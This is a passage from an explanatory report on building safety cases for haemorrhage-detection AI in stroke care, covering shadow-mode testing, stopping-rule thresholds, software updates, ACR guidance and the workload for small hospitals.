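Three months in shadow mode would cover about 150 suspected-stroke scans, about 137 of them without a haemorrhage. If the software raised false alarms on 7 of those 137 (5%), the true false-alarm rate would probably lie between 2% and 10%, which is precise enough to predict the radiologist's workload. The remaining 13 or so scans, which would show a haemorrhage, are too few to estimate reliably how often the software misses one.

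The hospital then runs the workflow drills described earlier. If a doctor orders the drug during a drill without a recorded reading, the first supporting claim is false, and the hospital should not go live until it has changed the protocol.

Clinician training should concentrate on how the software fails. Jia and colleagues argue that clinicians can judge a result better if they know the conditions in which the software tends to be wrong. For haemorrhage software, the training scans should include local examples of missed bleeds and false alarms.

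The ACR parameter also restricts who should use the software. It defines a qualified user as a licensed practitioner who can interpret the images without the AI. Some emergency doctors would not meet that definition, although they have the most to gain from a second reading. The specimen hospital would test how well each doctor reads scans without the AI, and require those who did not pass to call the remote radiologist for every patient.

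### Stopping rules

A stopping rule states in advance when the hospital will switch off the alerts. Without one, staff who have grown used to the software may explain away each bad result. A senior radiologist on duty should be able to apply the rule at night without waiting for a committee.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A patient receives the drug before a reader has recorded a finding | Suspend the alerts and review the protocol |
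| 11 or more false alarms in a block of 100 clear scans | Suspend the alerts and check recent changes to scanners and software |
| 11 or more misses in a block of 50 haemorrhages | Suspend the alerts and notify the manufacturer |
| More than 5 results or warnings in 100 arrive after three and a half minutes | Suspend the alerts until engineers have found the cause |
| The software version changes without notice | Return to shadow mode |

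If the false alarm rate is really 5%, the second rule will trigger by chance in about one block in 100. If the rate has risen to 15%, the rule will detect the rise about nine times in ten. This hospital takes a little over two months to accumulate 100 clear scans.

The rule on misses is much weaker. If the software's miss rate doubled from 10% to 20%, a block of 50 haemorrhages would trigger the rule only about four times in ten, and the hospital would need 11 months to collect that many cases. A lower limit would detect the change more often but also suspend good software more often. A single hospital cannot avoid this trade-off, which is a strong reason to pool results with other hospitals.

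### Updates and monitoring

An update can invalidate much of the evidence in a safety case. Lee, Zhu and colleagues warn that system owners may not control when a supplier changes a model, and the FDA can approve planned updates in advance. The ACR parameter advises manufacturers to notify customers before releasing a new version. A hospital should make this notice a term of the contract, along with the right to keep the old version until it has tested the new one.

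After each update, staff would test the new version on the archive scans and the difficult set, then run it in shadow mode for a few weeks. They should compare the two versions scan by scan, because a new version with the same overall sensitivity may miss different bleeds. If it does, doctors who have learned where the old version fails would need new examples.

For routine monitoring, Jia and colleagues recommend collecting data on each listed hazard and recording why clinicians disagreed with the software. The specimen hospital would therefore keep the logs described in the previous section and have an expert reread every treated patient's first scan. The rereading would take about eight and a half hours a year.

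Comparing the software with radiology reports is quicker but less reliable. In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025), language models read the reports of 29,766 head CTs to check a haemorrhage triage tool. The best model scored 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Newer models can probably read reports more accurately, but no model can find a bleed that the radiologist left out of the report.

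Another approach is to check each result as it appears. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) describes a group of separate models, tested on 2,919 scans, that analyse the same scan as a commercial product and estimate how reliable the product's result is. This check could give a warning before the injection, which a monthly audit cannot do. It would help least with the faintest bleeds, since the other models may miss them too.

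### What professional bodies ask for

The ACR's council approved the practice parameter at its 2026 annual meeting, and it took effect on 1 October. Under it, each department should set up a governance group with at least one physician, keep an inventory of its AI models and their versions, test them locally, train users and monitor performance. The preamble describes the parameter as an educational tool, not a legal standard of care.

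The parameter states that nobody should use triage software for diagnosis unless the practice has made an informed decision to use it "off-label". This is less restrictive about rule-out use than NICE's condition that a healthcare professional must review every scan. A US hospital that chose off-label use would be responsible for the consequences, and a safety case is the natural place to record its reasons.

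The parameter advises against communicating or permanently storing AI output until a physician has incorporated it into the usual report. This advice needs care in stroke, because a phone alert is useful only if it arrives before the report, and investigators need a record of what the software displayed. A hospital could reconcile these aims by keeping the output in a separate audit log, outside the patient's record.

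The ACR also runs a recognition programme called ARCH-AI, in which sites attest that they meet the criteria in *ARCH-AI Site Attestation Information*. These criteria are similar to those in the parameter. They describe sensible procedures, but sites do not have to argue that those procedures make a particular use safe. A department could meet all of them while its emergency doctors treated the absence of an AI alert as clearance to give thrombolysis. The ACR told the FDA in February 2026 that it intends the parameter to inform a future accreditation programme, which could involve stricter checks.

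Recognised sites must also register for Assess-AI, a national registry that compares the output of AI tools with radiology reports. Haemorrhage detection is one of the supported uses. According to ACR (2026), a language model extracts the findings from each report. Hospitals investigate disagreements locally and can compare their results with national figures. Axis Imaging News reports that the registry also tracks changes in scanners, protocols and software versions.

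Pooling data this way could reveal a faulty update far sooner than the specimen hospital's 11 months. But the registry also depends on what radiologists reported, and it does not show whether a patient received thrombolysis before anyone read the scan, so a hospital would still need to reread the scans of treated patients.

According to the ACR's announcement, both ARCH-AI and the parameter guide sites to "define stop rules". The parameter itself covers monitoring and retiring models, but it gives no thresholds for stopping and does not mention workflow drills, so hospitals have to set the thresholds and design the drills themselves.

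It is unclear how many hospitals do this work. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* describes radiology AI as commonly unmonitored after deployment. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many recommendations about ownership, feedback and retirement, but little direct evidence of how organisations monitor or retire models in practice.

### Whether small hospitals can afford it

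The obvious objection is cost. US hospitals receive no dedicated payment for testing AI, and small ones may have no data scientist or AI specialist. Jia and colleagues found that installing the prostate software required a lot of work from specialist IT staff, and each of the three trusts had to connect it differently. The hospital in their safety case had its own specialists to build the extra tools.

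Some of the work is easier to estimate. Rereading 200 archive scans would take about 28 hours of staff time, six one-hour drills with four staff another 24, and the yearly review about eight and a half. The first-year total is roughly 60 hours, before any IT work or writing. That is about an hour per patient treated at the specimen hospital, but more than two at a hospital that gives thrombolysis 23 times a year, because most of the work does not depend on the number of patients.

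Small hospitals can share much of the safety case. Accuracy tests, difficult scans, training cases and the basic argument can serve a whole stroke network if its members use the same software version. The seven Manchester trusts worked together in this way. ACR's *ARCH-AI Can Help Radiology Sites Safely and Effectively Implement AI* calls its programme low-cost, although the ACR has an interest in recruiting sites.

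Each hospital has to do other parts of the safety case itself, because they depend on who is on duty, which scanner is in use and whose phone receives the alert. These parts are also among the easiest. A drill takes an hour, and an order form that requires a named reader's finding protects patients even if the hospital never measures the software's miss rate.

Demanding too much of small hospitals could also cause harm. In the reading experiments, emergency doctors found more abnormalities with the software than without it, so a hospital that gives up on the alerts may miss bleeds that the software would have caught. If a small hospital can afford only the local checks, it could use the network's test results and require someone to read the scan before every injection. A hospital with nobody competent to read the scan at night should pay for remote reading before it pays for alerts.
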